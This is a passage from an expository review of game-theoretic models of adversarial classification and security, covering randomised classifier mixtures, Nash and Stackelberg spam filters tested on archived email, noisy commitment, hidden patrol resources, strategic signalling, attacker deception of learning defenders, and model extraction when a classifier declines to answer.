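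Their 2023 paper also offers a training method, BARRE, that aims for networks of similar strength. They report that its mixtures are about as robust as a single adversarially trained network or a conventional ensemble. The mixtures need a fraction of the ensemble's computation, because a randomised classifier runs only one model on each input while an ensemble runs all of them. The benefit is mainly this saving in computation, which is a good reason to use a mixture but a more modest claim than the 13-point gain in accuracy reported in 2020.

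More recent evidence in favour of published odds comes from strategic classification, which studies people who change their own data, with some effort or expense, to get a better decision. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) assume that these people know the odds but not which classifier will be drawn. They prove that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed one, and give conditions under which it is strictly better. On three datasets, choosing between two decision trees with equal probability beat the best fixed rule when changing the data was neither very easy nor very hard. One plausible reason is that someone who would change their data for certain success may not make the same change for a half chance.

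### Conditions for relying on chance

The defender has to draw a new model for each input and keep the draw secret. If it draws only once each morning, an attacker that can identify the model from a few queries can target that model for the rest of the day. In the first example, this raises the attacker's average success rate from 42.5% to 57.5%. A predictable random-number generator would have the same effect.

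Repeated attempts are harder to deal with, because every new draw gives the attacker another chance. Suppose one success is enough, as when someone is trying to get a fraudulent payment approved. In the first example, an attacker that can submit each picture twice succeeds on 53.75% of pictures. The even mix is then barely better for the defender than always running B, which the attacker fools on 55% of pictures however many times it tries. With three attempts, the attacker succeeds against the mix on 59.4% of pictures, so the defender would do better to always run B. With unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds on all 65% of pictures where it can fool at least one model.

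A defender that can't limit retries should therefore be wary of randomising, but learning the odds is a separate issue from retrying. Geary and Gouk find that randomised rules, unlike fixed ones, stay robust when people pool what they have observed. Pooled observations can reveal the odds, but these were already public.

Finally, the models must have different weaknesses, and the defender has to check this by attacking the whole mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect the condition to be hard to meet in practice, because perturbations transfer between models. Measuring how well attacks on one model work on another is easier, but the three-network test shows how misleading the result can be.

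## Which model predicted better for spam filters, whose attackers do not simply want the opposite?

The games on image classifiers were zero-sum by definition, because they counted every extra error as a gain for the attacker. A spammer instead wants its message to arrive and still be worth reading, and doesn't care about the filter's other mistakes. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer at the University of Potsdam built a Nash model and a Stackelberg model of this conflict and tested filters trained on each. The best filters of each kind did about equally well, but none of the spammers in the tests had seen any of the filters.

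### What the filter and the senders want

The filter represents an email as a list x of numbers that record which words it contains. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and blocks the email if the score is positive. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email. Senders can change each email xᵢ into an edited version zᵢ. In the logistic version of the model, the two sides try to minimise these costs:

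- Filter: Σᵢ aᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·zᵢ)) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²
- Senders: Σᵢ bᵢ log(1 + exp(w·zᵢ)) + (κ/2n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The first term of the filter's cost function grows when an email gets the wrong score. The second penalises large weights, a standard way to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its n training emails. The senders' first term grows with the score, because the filter blocks emails with high scores. Their second term penalises editing, because disguising a sales pitch makes it less persuasive. The factors aᵢ and bᵢ represent how much each email matters to each side.

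A single player represents all senders, honest and abusive. On legitimate email, the two sides have the same loss, because both want it delivered. On spam their interests conflict, but the game is still not zero-sum, because their total loss changes with the score. At a score of 0, each side loses 0.69, for a total of 1.39. At a score of 3, the filter loses 0.05 and the senders lose 3.05, for a total of 3.10.

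The two sides may also care about different emails. A provider can lose business by blocking a legitimate message, while missed spam uses some storage and processing. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, tested a case in which the provider could delete detected spam but had to store everything else, at a cost proportional to file size. At almost every rate of delivering legitimate email, their Nash filter needed less storage than the alternatives, including one that treated the two sides' losses as exact opposites. Without storage costs, the filter based on opposite losses did as well as the Nash filter on one collection of emails and slightly better on the other.

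### If neither side sees the other's choice

In the Nash version, the filter picks its weights and the senders pick their edits at the same time. The tables for image classifiers often had no equilibrium in fixed choices. In the spam game, both sides choose from a continuous range and have convex (bowl-shaped) losses, so at least one such equilibrium exists if the ranges are bounded.

A prediction game may have several equilibria, however. If the filter plays its part of one and the senders play theirs of another, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both, and they cannot coordinate because neither sees the other's choice. Zero-sum games and the airport security games avoid this problem because each side can play its part of any equilibrium without knowing which one the other chose.

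A theorem in the 2009 paper stated that the equilibrium is unique if the two losses are smooth and convex and move in opposite directions as the score rises. The mathematician Christian Kanzow then found a flaw in the proof, which relied on the false inference that because two matrices each had eigenvalues with positive real parts, their sum did too.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, replaced the theorem with one that has stricter conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, as the two logistic losses above do. The penalties ρ and κ must also be large enough. If all emails matter equally, the equilibrium in the logistic version is unique when

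ρκ ≥ 1.

The easier it is for senders to edit their emails, the more strongly the filter must restrain its weights. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the team's tests, the algorithm still reached the same equilibrium from every random starting point when ρκ was as low as a quarter. At much lower values, some runs reached different equilibria or none.

The team called the resulting filter Nash logistic regression, after the standard method that uses the same loss without an opponent. They also built a Nash version of the support vector machine, another standard classifier. Its usual loss has a sharp corner, which violates the smoothness condition, so they replaced the corner with a piece of a cosine curve.

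One of their algorithms adds up how much each side could reduce its loss by changing only its own choice. It adjusts both choices until this total reaches zero, which happens only at an equilibrium. Running it took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter.

### If the senders see the filter

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the filter commit first. The senders see its weights and choose the edits that minimise their own cost. The filter foresees this, so its problem has one minimisation inside another:

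choose w to minimise the filter's cost at (w, z), where z minimises the senders' cost given w.

Problems of this two-level kind are hard for computers in general, even when every formula in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs easier by letting senders move an email to any point in the space of word lists, including points that no real email could occupy, such as one with half a word. The best edit then always has the form

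zᵢ = xᵢ − tᵢw.

The senders therefore lower each word's number in proportion to its weight, which leaves only the distance tᵢ to find. In the logistic version with equally important emails, tᵢ is 1/κ times a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the edited email's score. An email that already scores well below zero hardly changes, so the model predicts little editing of legitimate messages. With κ = 4, it predicted about 32 word changes per spam email and 3 per legitimate one.

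Substituting this formula into the filter's objective leaves a single minimisation over w and the distances tᵢ. This problem is not convex, so the standard solver that Brückner and Scheffer used may stop at a solution that is better only than those nearby. Later researchers found exact methods for a version in which both sides use squared-error losses. The first methods relied on semidefinite programs, which are slow to solve for large data sets. A much faster method from 2022 converts the problem into least squares with the solution constrained to a sphere.

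The filter must know the senders' costs in both games. As in the security games, the attacker needs to know less in the Stackelberg version, where the published weights and its own costs are enough. In the Nash version, the attacker must know the filter's cost as well as its own. The filter's cost depends on the training emails, so a spammer would need those emails, or a similar sample, to work out the equilibrium.

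### An example with one number

A small invented example shows how the two filters differ. Suppose the filter looks at one number, which is 1 in an unedited spam message, and gives it weight w. The sender changes the number to z, so the message's score is wz. The filter minimizes −wz + w²/2, which rewards a high score but penalizes large weights. The sender minimizes wz + (z − 1)²/2, which rewards a low score but penalizes large edits. If the sender knows w, its best edit is z = 1 − w.

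| How the filter chooses its weight | Weight w | Edited number z | Score wz | Filter's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the sender** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| **Nash** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| **Stackelberg** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.167 | 0.278 |

A filter that ignores the sender's response relies so heavily on the number that the sender removes it. The Stackelberg filter gives the number the smallest weight because its designer accounts for the extra editing that a larger weight would provoke. Both sides do better with this filter than in the Nash game, which can happen when a game is not zero-sum.

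The spam message's score, however, is 0.22, lower than the 0.25 in the Nash game. The filter's whole gain comes from a smaller penalty on its weight, and that penalty is a training device, not a harm to the provider. A filter can therefore do better on its training objective without catching more spam.

In prediction games of this kind, committing first can't increase the filter's loss, because the provider could publish the Nash weights, which are fixed and involve no secret random draw. As with the image classifiers, publishing could hurt the filter far more against senders who had not already worked out the equilibrium.

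### Tests on archived email

The 2011 tests used four collections of email:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 169,612 | 2007–2010 |
| **Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap** | 128,117 | 1999–2006 |
| **The researchers' own email** | 108,178 | 2005–2010 |
| **TREC 2007, a public benchmark** | 75,496 | April–July 2007 |

Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, and repeated this 20 times. They divided the later emails into 20 chronological blocks, so that they tested each filter on messages written after its training data. They scored the filters by the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks.

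Four collections of 20 blocks each gave 80 comparisons between every pair of methods. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins and losses for three game-based filters. One Stackelberg filter uses the logistic loss above as the senders' loss, and the other uses the score itself. The worst-case filter assumes that senders alter each spam message in whatever way hurts the filter most.

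| Opponent | Nash logistic regression | Stackelberg, logistic loss | Stackelberg, linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 72–0 | 57–5 | 48–6 |
| **Support vector machine** | 72–0 | 69–6 | 54–6 |
| **Worst-case support vector machine** | 40–6 | 30–18 | 23–20 |
| **Nash logistic regression** | – | 16–14 | 17–33 |

Brückner and Scheffer emphasise that the logistic Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against every other method. However, it effectively tied with the Nash filter, with a margin of two wins and no significant difference in 50 of the 80 comparisons. The Nash filter was more reliable against the ordinary filters, never losing to either of them. It also clearly beat the linear Stackelberg filter, and beat a third Stackelberg filter, built on worst-case losses, by 57 to 2.

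The choice of the senders' loss therefore mattered more than the order of moves. All three Stackelberg filters assume that the spammer sees the weights, yet the gap between their performance and the Nash filter's ranges from none to very large.

In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) tested both approaches again on the same collections. The Nash support vector machine beat ordinary logistic regression by 71 to 2 and the ordinary support vector machine by 65 to 2. The logistic Stackelberg filter beat them by 68 to 5 and 63 to 5. These records are also close, but the comparison is weaker because the Nash and Stackelberg filters were never tested against each other. Brückner also set the penalty for editing in advance for the Nash filters but tuned it separately in each run for the Stackelberg ones.

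Both kinds of filter had the largest advantage over ordinary filters when training data were scarce. On the email provider's collection, this advantage shrank as the number of training emails grew from 50 to 3,200. A large provider has far more emails than that, so it might gain little from either model. On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well, probably because the collection covers only three months and spammers had little time to change their messages.

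### What a test of disclosure would need

These experiments used archived email to compare ways of training a filter. The spammers had never seen the filters being tested, though they had presumably adapted to others in use at the time. The results therefore show which model of a spammer helps a filter handle later email, but not how spammers would have reacted if a provider had published its weights.

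Brückner and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by simulating the spammer. They trained an ordinary filter and a Nash filter, then scored each on unedited emails and on emails edited as a sender would edit them at the Nash equilibrium. The simulated sender used its own sample of emails and had no access to either filter. The table gives the F-measure for logistic regression.

| Collection | Ordinary filter, unedited | Nash filter, unedited | Ordinary filter, edited | Nash filter, edited |
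|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| **Mailing lists** | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| **Researchers' email** | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| **TREC 2007** | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Whether the Nash filter is worth using depends on how likely the sender is to edit. On the provider's email, it loses 0.033 if the sender does nothing and gains 0.013 if the sender edits, so it is worth using only if the chance of editing is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%.

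A test of disclosure would also need to score the ordinary, Nash and Stackelberg filters, each on emails edited in response to that filter's actual weights. The difference between this score and the filter's score against a sender who hadn't seen it would show how much publishing the filter hurts its performance.

Even then, the answer would depend on how burdensome editing is for spammers, and both models require an assumed value for this, κ. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate κ from the newest emails available at training time, but changing it had almost no effect on the results for those emails, although it did affect results on later ones. They concluded that κ is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of future email or other knowledge about the senders.

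### Should a filter assume that the spammer knows it?

Brückner and colleagues call full knowledge of the filter "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their security measures. This is a good reason to doubt the Stackelberg model's assumption that spammers know every weight. But secrecy also makes the Nash model less realistic, because providers that keep their filters secret presumably keep their training emails secret too, and without those emails a spammer can't easily work out the equilibrium.

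The 2011 paper gives reasons to assume that the spammer knows the filter. Spammers can test a filter and see what gets through, so they may know a good deal that the provider never published. The Nash strategy loses its guarantee if the spammer has such information, if there are several equilibria, or if the spammer fails to find the right one. The Stackelberg filter avoids these problems, but it does rely on the spammer to minimise the cost that the model assigns to it.

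Brückner matches each model to a kind of spam filtering. The Nash game is a better fit for a provider that screens outgoing email, because the provider may block a spammer's account after a bad guess, leaving the spammer little chance to react. The Stackelberg game fits a security company that regularly releases a filter for customers' own computers, because spammers can study a copy until the next release. This case is close to actual disclosure, since anyone who installs the product can test messages on it in private.

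A provider that doesn't know whether a spammer has seen its filter's weight can compare how much each wrong guess would raise the filter's cost. In the one-number example, if the spammer hasn't seen the weight and so makes the Nash edit, using the Stackelberg weight instead of the Nash weight raises the cost from −0.125 to −0.111. If the spammer has seen the weight, using the Nash weight instead of the Stackelberg weight raises the cost by 0.042, three times as much. Planning for a fully informed spammer is therefore better whenever the chance that the spammer learns the weight is above 25%. Other costs would give a different threshold, but a provider can reasonably plan for full knowledge even if it thinks a leak is unlikely.

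## What changes when each side hides something from the other?

A spammer who sends test messages through a filter learns something about the filter's weights but not everything, and so knows more than the attacker in a Nash game and less than the attacker in a Stackelberg game. Each side may also hide things that neither game includes. A defender may have more protection than it shows, and an attacker may pretend to want something it doesn't.

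### Commitments that the follower sees imperfectly

A leader gains from committing first only if the follower knows about the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in what the follower sees can destroy this gain. In the four-cell example from earlier, the follower does best by playing left against up and right against down. The leader gets 3 by visibly committing to down, but only 2 if the follower can't see its move.

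Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move, and the report is wrong with a small probability ε. If the follower is certain the leader plays down, it treats any report of "up" as an error and still plays right. The leader can then play up and get 4, so playing down is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in fixed choices is up and left, the same as when the follower sees nothing.

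Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Suppose the leader plays down with probability 1 − ε. A report of "up" is then equally likely to be true or false, because a true one has probability ε(1 − ε) and a false one has probability (1 − ε)ε. The follower is indifferent after such a report, and in equilibrium it plays right with probability

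(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε),

which makes the leader indifferent too. After a report of "down", it always plays right. With ε = 1%, the leader plays down 99% of the time and gets about 2.99. Even with ε = 10%, it gets 2.875, so it keeps most of its advantage.

In a third equilibrium, the leader nearly always plays up and gets little more than 2. Theory doesn't settle which of the three equilibria people will play, so Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this on students. Their game has the same incentives as the four-cell example, multiplied by 1.6. Each version had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against different opponents. The table shows how many leaders made the move that corresponds to down.

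| Chance of a wrong report | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 15 | 14 |
| **1%** | 13 | 19 |
| **10%** | 7 | 14 |

Clearly noticeable noise discouraged leaders from committing at first, but more of them did so as they gained experience. Leaders made no such progress without noise, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom. Followers learned the leader's true move after every round, which probably helped, but attackers may not get such clear feedback.

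The result for small errors also holds more generally. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, if the payoffs contain no coincidences, at least one equilibrium outcome of the fully observed game approximately survives when observations are slightly noisy.

Commitment may also lose its value when the follower can observe the leader's move accurately but at a cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small observation cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were invisible. A follower who is sure of the leader's move has no reason to bear the cost of checking it, and without that check the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision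 of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it also keeps its value in contests where the follower can choose how much to spend on a more precise signal. A defender that would gain from a commitment would still do well to make it free and easy to verify.

In a zero-sum game the defender has nothing to gain from being seen, so noise can only help it. Take the invented payoff table from the beginning, where disclosing the choice of model raised the error from 32% to 35%. Suppose the attacker gets a report of which model is running, and the report is right with probability a, which is at least one half. The defender's best response is to run the undefended model with probability

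q = 3(1 − a)/(3 + 4a),

and the error is then 35 − 10q. A report that is right half the time is worthless, and the error stays at 32%. At 75% accuracy the error is 33.75%, and at 90% it is about 34.5%. The harm from a leak therefore grows steadily with its accuracy, without the sudden jump that Bagwell found in the value of a fixed commitment.

### Hiding part of the defence

Police forces use plainclothes officers and unmarked cars, even though in Stackelberg models the defender usually does better by letting the attacker see the odds. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) examines when each approach is better. The earlier finding that the same odds often work in both the Stackelberg and the Nash game doesn't answer this, because it assumes that the attacker knows how many resources the defender has. In the paper's model,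 the defender can hide some of its resources but can't pretend to have more than it does.

In their example, a small police station has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the others. An attacker chooses one of three districts, A, B or C. If no unit is there, the attacker gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C. If a unit is there, the attacker gains nothing. The game is zero-sum, so the station loses whatever the attacker gains. The table shows the probability that each district has a unit.

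| District | One unit | Two units, both visible | Two units, one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
| **B** | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the attacker always knows the number of units and the odds, a station with one unit loses 6. A station with two units can make every district worth only 1.5 to the attacker, so it loses 1.5.

Now suppose that a station with two units always hides one. The attacker sees a single unit every day and has to judge whether there is another. Bayes' rule gives the probability that there is not:

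P(one unit | one visible) = ½ / (½ + ½h),

where h is how often a station with two units hides one. If h = 1, the answer is one half, so seeing a single unit tells the attacker nothing new. If h were one half, the answer would be two-thirds. The attacker can't observe h, but in equilibrium it can infer it from what a station with two units would want to do.

The attacker therefore expects to gain 6 from attacking district A or B if the station has one unit and nothing if it has two, which averages 3. That is still more than the 2 it could get from C, where there is never a patrol, so it attacks A or B. A station with two units then loses nothing instead of 1.5.

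The attacker in this example knows the station is hiding something. The station could even publish its plans for both kinds of day, because the attacker has already inferred them. The station only needs to hide which kind of day it is, and this helps only if one-unit days are common enough. If the station had two units on more than two-thirds of days, A and B would be worth less than 2 on average and the attacker would switch to C.

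Guo and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game of this kind, every type of defender does at least as well in an equilibrium with hidden resources as it would by committing openly. This is because each type can still use the probabilities it would have published, and those limit the attacker's gain whatever the attacker believes.

Committing openly can be better than hiding when the game is not zero-sum. Suppose catching an attacker in C is worth 8 to the station and everything else stays the same. A station with two units still gets 0 if it hides one. If it shows both and covers the districts as before, all three are equally attractive to the attacker. An attacker that breaks the tie in the station's favour attacks C, which gives the station ¼ × 8 − ¾ × 2 = 0.5 on average.

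A second theorem covers defenders whose possible numbers of resources are so similar that the same group of targets is worth attacking whatever the true number is. Secrecy then has an equilibrium in which no type of defender does better than it would by committing openly. In that equilibrium, the attacker behaves the same way against every type, so the defender gains nothing by hiding the number and gives up whatever it could have gained from a visible commitment. The police example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because it takes five-thirds of a unit to make A and B no more attractive than C. A station with one unit therefore protects two districts, while a station that openly has two units protects all three.

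Guo and colleagues also compared secrecy with open commitment in random games with 20 targets and between one and eight resources. They varied how closely the defender's payoffs mirrored the attacker's, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (zero-sum). On average, secrecy was better above about 0.93 and open commitment was better below that. They think this partly explains why real security forces use both, since many security problems are close to zero-sum. The image-classifier games are zero-sum, so they fall in the range where secrecy is better, but spam filtering could easily fall below it.

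### Telling the attacker something selectively

In a zero-sum game, leaking the result of a defender's random draw can only hurt the defender. In other games, the defender can gain by revealing part of the result, as Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) showed in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*. In their example, n − 1 air marshals protect 2n equally important flights. With n = 10, nine marshals protect 20 flights, and each flight has a marshal with probability 45%.

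An attack gives the attacker 1 and the defender −2 if the flight has no marshal, and −1 and 1 if it has one. If the attacker does nothing, both get 0. When the probability of a marshal is 0.45, the attacker expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The defender then expects 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 = −0.65, a large loss even though the attack was almost deterred.

Now suppose the captain announces that a marshal is on board on every flight that has one, and on nine in eleven of the flights that don't. Passengers hear the announcement on 90% of flights, and it is true on half of those. An attacker that hears it expects 0 from attacking, so it may as well give up. If the captain says nothing, the attacker knows there is no marshal and attacks. This happens on 10% of flights, so the defender's expected payoff rises from −0.65 to −0.2, while the attacker's stays at 0.1.

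The attacker is indifferent after hearing the announcement, but the defender can break the tie at little loss. If the captain makes the false announcement on 80% of flights without marshals, instead of about 82%, the attacker strictly prefers to give up, and the defender gets −0.22.

Signals of this kind help with a given target exactly when

E × (d₁a₀ − a₁d₀) < 0,

where E is the attacker's expected payoff from attacking, and a and d are the attacker's and defender's payoffs from an attack on a protected (1) or unprotected (0) target. In the example, this is 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1. In a zero-sum game the bracket is always zero, so signals can't help. The condition can also hold when the attacker would otherwise stay away and the defender badly wants to catch it. The signal then lures the attacker in, as a decoy would.

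Like other commitments, this one must be binding. If the captain claimed to have a marshal on every flight, the attacker would ignore the announcement.

### Intruders who know everything, something or nothing

The attacker on the plane knows how often the captain lies. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) also consider attackers with mistaken beliefs. In their model, an intruder has broken into a computer network and moves from one weak point to the next towards a valuable target, while the defender has only a few sensors to stop the intruder.

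An informed intruder knows where every sensor is. A blind intruder assumes each possible location is equally likely to have one. A partly informed intruder has beliefs that the defender can predict statistically, because it has planted clues for the intruder to find. The intruder's payoff is its chance of reaching the target before the defender next intervenes. In the experiments, each step succeeds with probability two-thirds, so a two-step route works 44% of the time and a five-step route 13%.

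Kouam and Rass illustrate the value of secrecy with a network of six nodes. Two short routes each succeed 80% of the time without a sensor, and a longer route succeeds 35% of the time. The defender has one sensor. An intruder that knows where the sensor is can always take a short route without one and succeed 80% of the time. An intruder that thinks the sensor is equally likely to be in any of the four possible locations expects to succeed on a short route 0.75 × 80% = 60% of the time.

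However, the model doesn't let the defender choose locations randomly, because Kouam and Rass think that organisations find this difficult. If the defender tossed a fair coin to decide which short route to guard, an intruder who knew this would still expect only 40% from either short route and 35% from the long one. In this network, the defender would gain more from randomising openly than from secrecy, as measured by the comparison of 80% with 60%.

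The value of information also depends on the shape of the network. For the MiR100, a mobile industrial robot, the best sensor locations and the intruder's chance of success were the same for all three kinds of intruder. Most routes pass through a few bottlenecks, so the defender should guard those whatever the intruder knows. Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application, has many alternative routes and no such bottleneck, so the best locations depended on what the intruder believed. With five sensors, the optimised locations reduced the intruder's chance of success to about 9%, compared with 27.5% if the defender guarded the shortest route.

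An intruder with mistaken beliefs can't do better than one with full knowledge, so planting clues is never worse for the defender than revealing everything. But the defender gains because the intruder believes the clues. The attacker in the police example knows that the station hides units and allows for this, and an intruder that suspected planted clues could allow for them too. Even the blind intruder is easier to beat than an attacker in a Nash game, because it doesn't consider where a sensible defender would put its sensors.

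### Attackers that pretend to want something else

So far, the defender has known the attacker's aims. In practice, the defender may have to learn them from the attacker's behaviour, for instance by trying different odds and watching how the attacker responds. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit this learning process.

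One guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from A or 1 from B, but nothing if the target is guarded. A defender that knows these gains guards A three-quarters of the time and B the rest, so the attacker expects to gain 0.75 from either target. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, it attacks A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

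Suppose the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that both targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker hits A and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender loses 0.5. The defender cannot detect the pretence because the attacker keeps acting like someone who values the targets equally.

The attacker here has pretended that the game is zero-sum, and Gan and colleagues prove that a similar deception works in all security games of this basic type. The attacker can always get its best result by leading the defender to learn the defender's own maximin strategy, which gives the highest payoff the defender can guarantee against any attacker. A defender that optimises against a reported set of aims never accepts less than this payoff, so the target the attacker hits must have at least enough cover to provide it. The maximin strategy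 gives each target only that minimum, so the attacker can't do better than to hit the target it prefers under that strategy.

A defender could have worked out its maximin strategy without observing the attacker, so its effort to learn was wasted. But the attacker's pretence can't push the defender's payoff below the level that strategy guarantees. The analysis leaves out any losses from the learning period and assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards.

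The defender can do better by deciding in advance how it will respond to each set of aims it might learn, and letting the attacker know. In the example, the defender could guard A 50% of the time and B only 49% when the attacker appears to value both equally. An attacker that really valued both equally would attack B, so an attacker that is only pretending to must also attack B or reveal the pretence. The pretender then gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it could get by being honest.

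But changing the defender's response to one set of apparent aims isn't enough, because the attacker could pretend that A is worth 1.01 and again gain almost 1.5. The policy has to cover every plausible pretence. Gan and colleagues give an efficient way to find the best policy, by a worst-case measure, for a finite list of possible attackers, and a rougher method for when the defender has no such list. Both methods substantially improved the defender's results in simulations.

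*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) works through a similar problem but assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims. A ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher loses 1 if caught. If not caught, the poacher gains either 3 in area 1 and ⅓ in area 2, or 1 in either area, depending on black-market prices. The two cases are equally likely. The ranger gains 1 for a capture in area 1 and 0.99 for a capture in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher succeeds.

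Against the poacher with unequal gains, the ranger's best plan is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then expects a payoff of 0 and the ranger expects 0.5. Against the poacher with equal gains, the ranger splits its time evenly and both expect 0. The poacher with unequal gains therefore pretends to be the one with equal gains and attacks area 1, which raises its expected payoff to 1 and lowers the ranger's to 0.

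The ranger can prevent this deception with a very small change. When it sees a poacher with apparently equal gains, it patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, so that a genuine poacher of this kind prefers area 2. An imitator would also have to attack area 2, where it would lose ⅓ on average, so it has no reason to imitate. This policy lowers the ranger's payoff against the genuine poacher by 0.005 but restores its payoff of 0.5 against the other poacher. The ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception or uses the best single plan against both.

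Finding such a policy is much harder in general than in this example. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the best policy well in every Stackelberg game with this kind of deception. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise its response to each report and uses only policies under which the follower does best by reporting honestly. Deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower that pretends to prefer cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate, and both end up better off.

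A spam filter that estimates how much senders dislike editing their messages could have the same problem. Senders who expect the provider to learn from their behaviour might edit less than they would like for a while, so that the provider trains a less cautious filter. The tests on archived email can't show whether senders would do this.

### Declining to answer near the boundary

A defender may also be unsure how much the attacker already knows. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) examines this problem for classifiers that may decline to answer, as when a bank sends a payment for manual review. The bank's filter accepts payments with a risk score below a threshold b and can decline to decide on 30% of ordinary payments. It could choose these payments at random or choose those with scores closest to b.

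Suppose an attacker knows b and wants the filter to accept a payment just below it. If the filter declines at random, each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, but if it declines near the boundary, no such attempt succeeds and the attacker must use a payment with a clearly safer score.

An attacker that doesn't know b can learn from a refusal if the filter declines only near the boundary, because the refusal shows that b is close to the score the attacker just tried. A refusal made at random gives it no information about b. Honest users can also learn a secret rule from its decisions, but this attacker sends queries to copy the rule, which researchers call model extraction.

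Gaikwad gives bounds on how many queries the attacker needs before its copy disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, they are

- d/ε in the worst case, if the filter declines at random, and
- d log(1/ε), if it declines near the boundary.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the family is. For linear classifiers, d is one more than the number of features, so 68 features give d = 69. With ε = 2%, d/ε is then 3,450, while d log₂(1/ε) is about 390.

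The first bound comes from a case where the possible classifiers differ only on d rare inputs, which together make up a little more than a share ε of ordinary traffic. The attacker has to learn the labels of most of these inputs. If its queries resemble ordinary traffic, it meets each one about once in every d/ε queries. The second bound comes from binary search. The attacker picks a line that crosses the boundary and tests the midpoint. A label shows which half contains the crossing, and a refusal shows that the crossing is very close. Each query halves the remaining interval, so the attacker needs about log₂(1/ε) queries to locate one crossing, and it repeats this for d crossings.

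The comparison is less damaging to the boundary rule than it looks, because the same binary search works with labels alone. If the filter declines at random, an attacker that can submit any input can run the search and repeat each query that gets no answer. With 30% refusals, that takes about 1.4 times as many queries. Gaikwad acknowledges this for a single feature but maintains that the gap remains in harder cases. However, the search in the proof uses labels in the same way in any number of dimensions. The large gap therefore seems to require an attacker that is limited to something like ordinary traffic when the filter declines at random, but can choose its queries freely when the filter declines near the boundary. Even by Gaikwad's bounds, the gap disappears for linear classifiers when the data follow a bell curve or a similar distribution.

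The second bound also requires the filter to decline only inputs within about ε of the boundary. If the band of declined inputs is much wider, a refusal locates the boundary only roughly, and the attacker gets no labels inside the band to refine its estimate. An attacker that knew the band's exact width could still find the boundary by searching for the band's edge, but a slightly irregular band would prevent this. A wide band can therefore protect the boundary from both kinds of attacker, but the filter then declines many ordinary inputs.

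Mixing the two rules gives limited protection against an attacker that knows the boundary. If the filter uses the random rule for half its queries and the boundary rule for the other half, each attempt near the boundary succeeds 35% of the time, so the attacker needs about three tries on average. Using the random rule for only a tenth of the queries raises the average to about 14 tries.

Gaikwad's experiments on copying a classifier test answers that reveal more than a refusal does. On seven classification tasks, one attacker received only labels, and another also received the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The second attacker needed between 5 and 200 times fewer queries to get within 2% of the original. On a task that predicts income from 68 features, a copy made from 200 random queries with labels alone disagreed with the original on 9.5% of inputs. Disagreement was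 5.3% for a published attack that chooses its queries more carefully and 1.8% for the attacker with the extra information. This is good evidence against giving out such explanations freely, but it doesn't show how much a bare refusal reveals.

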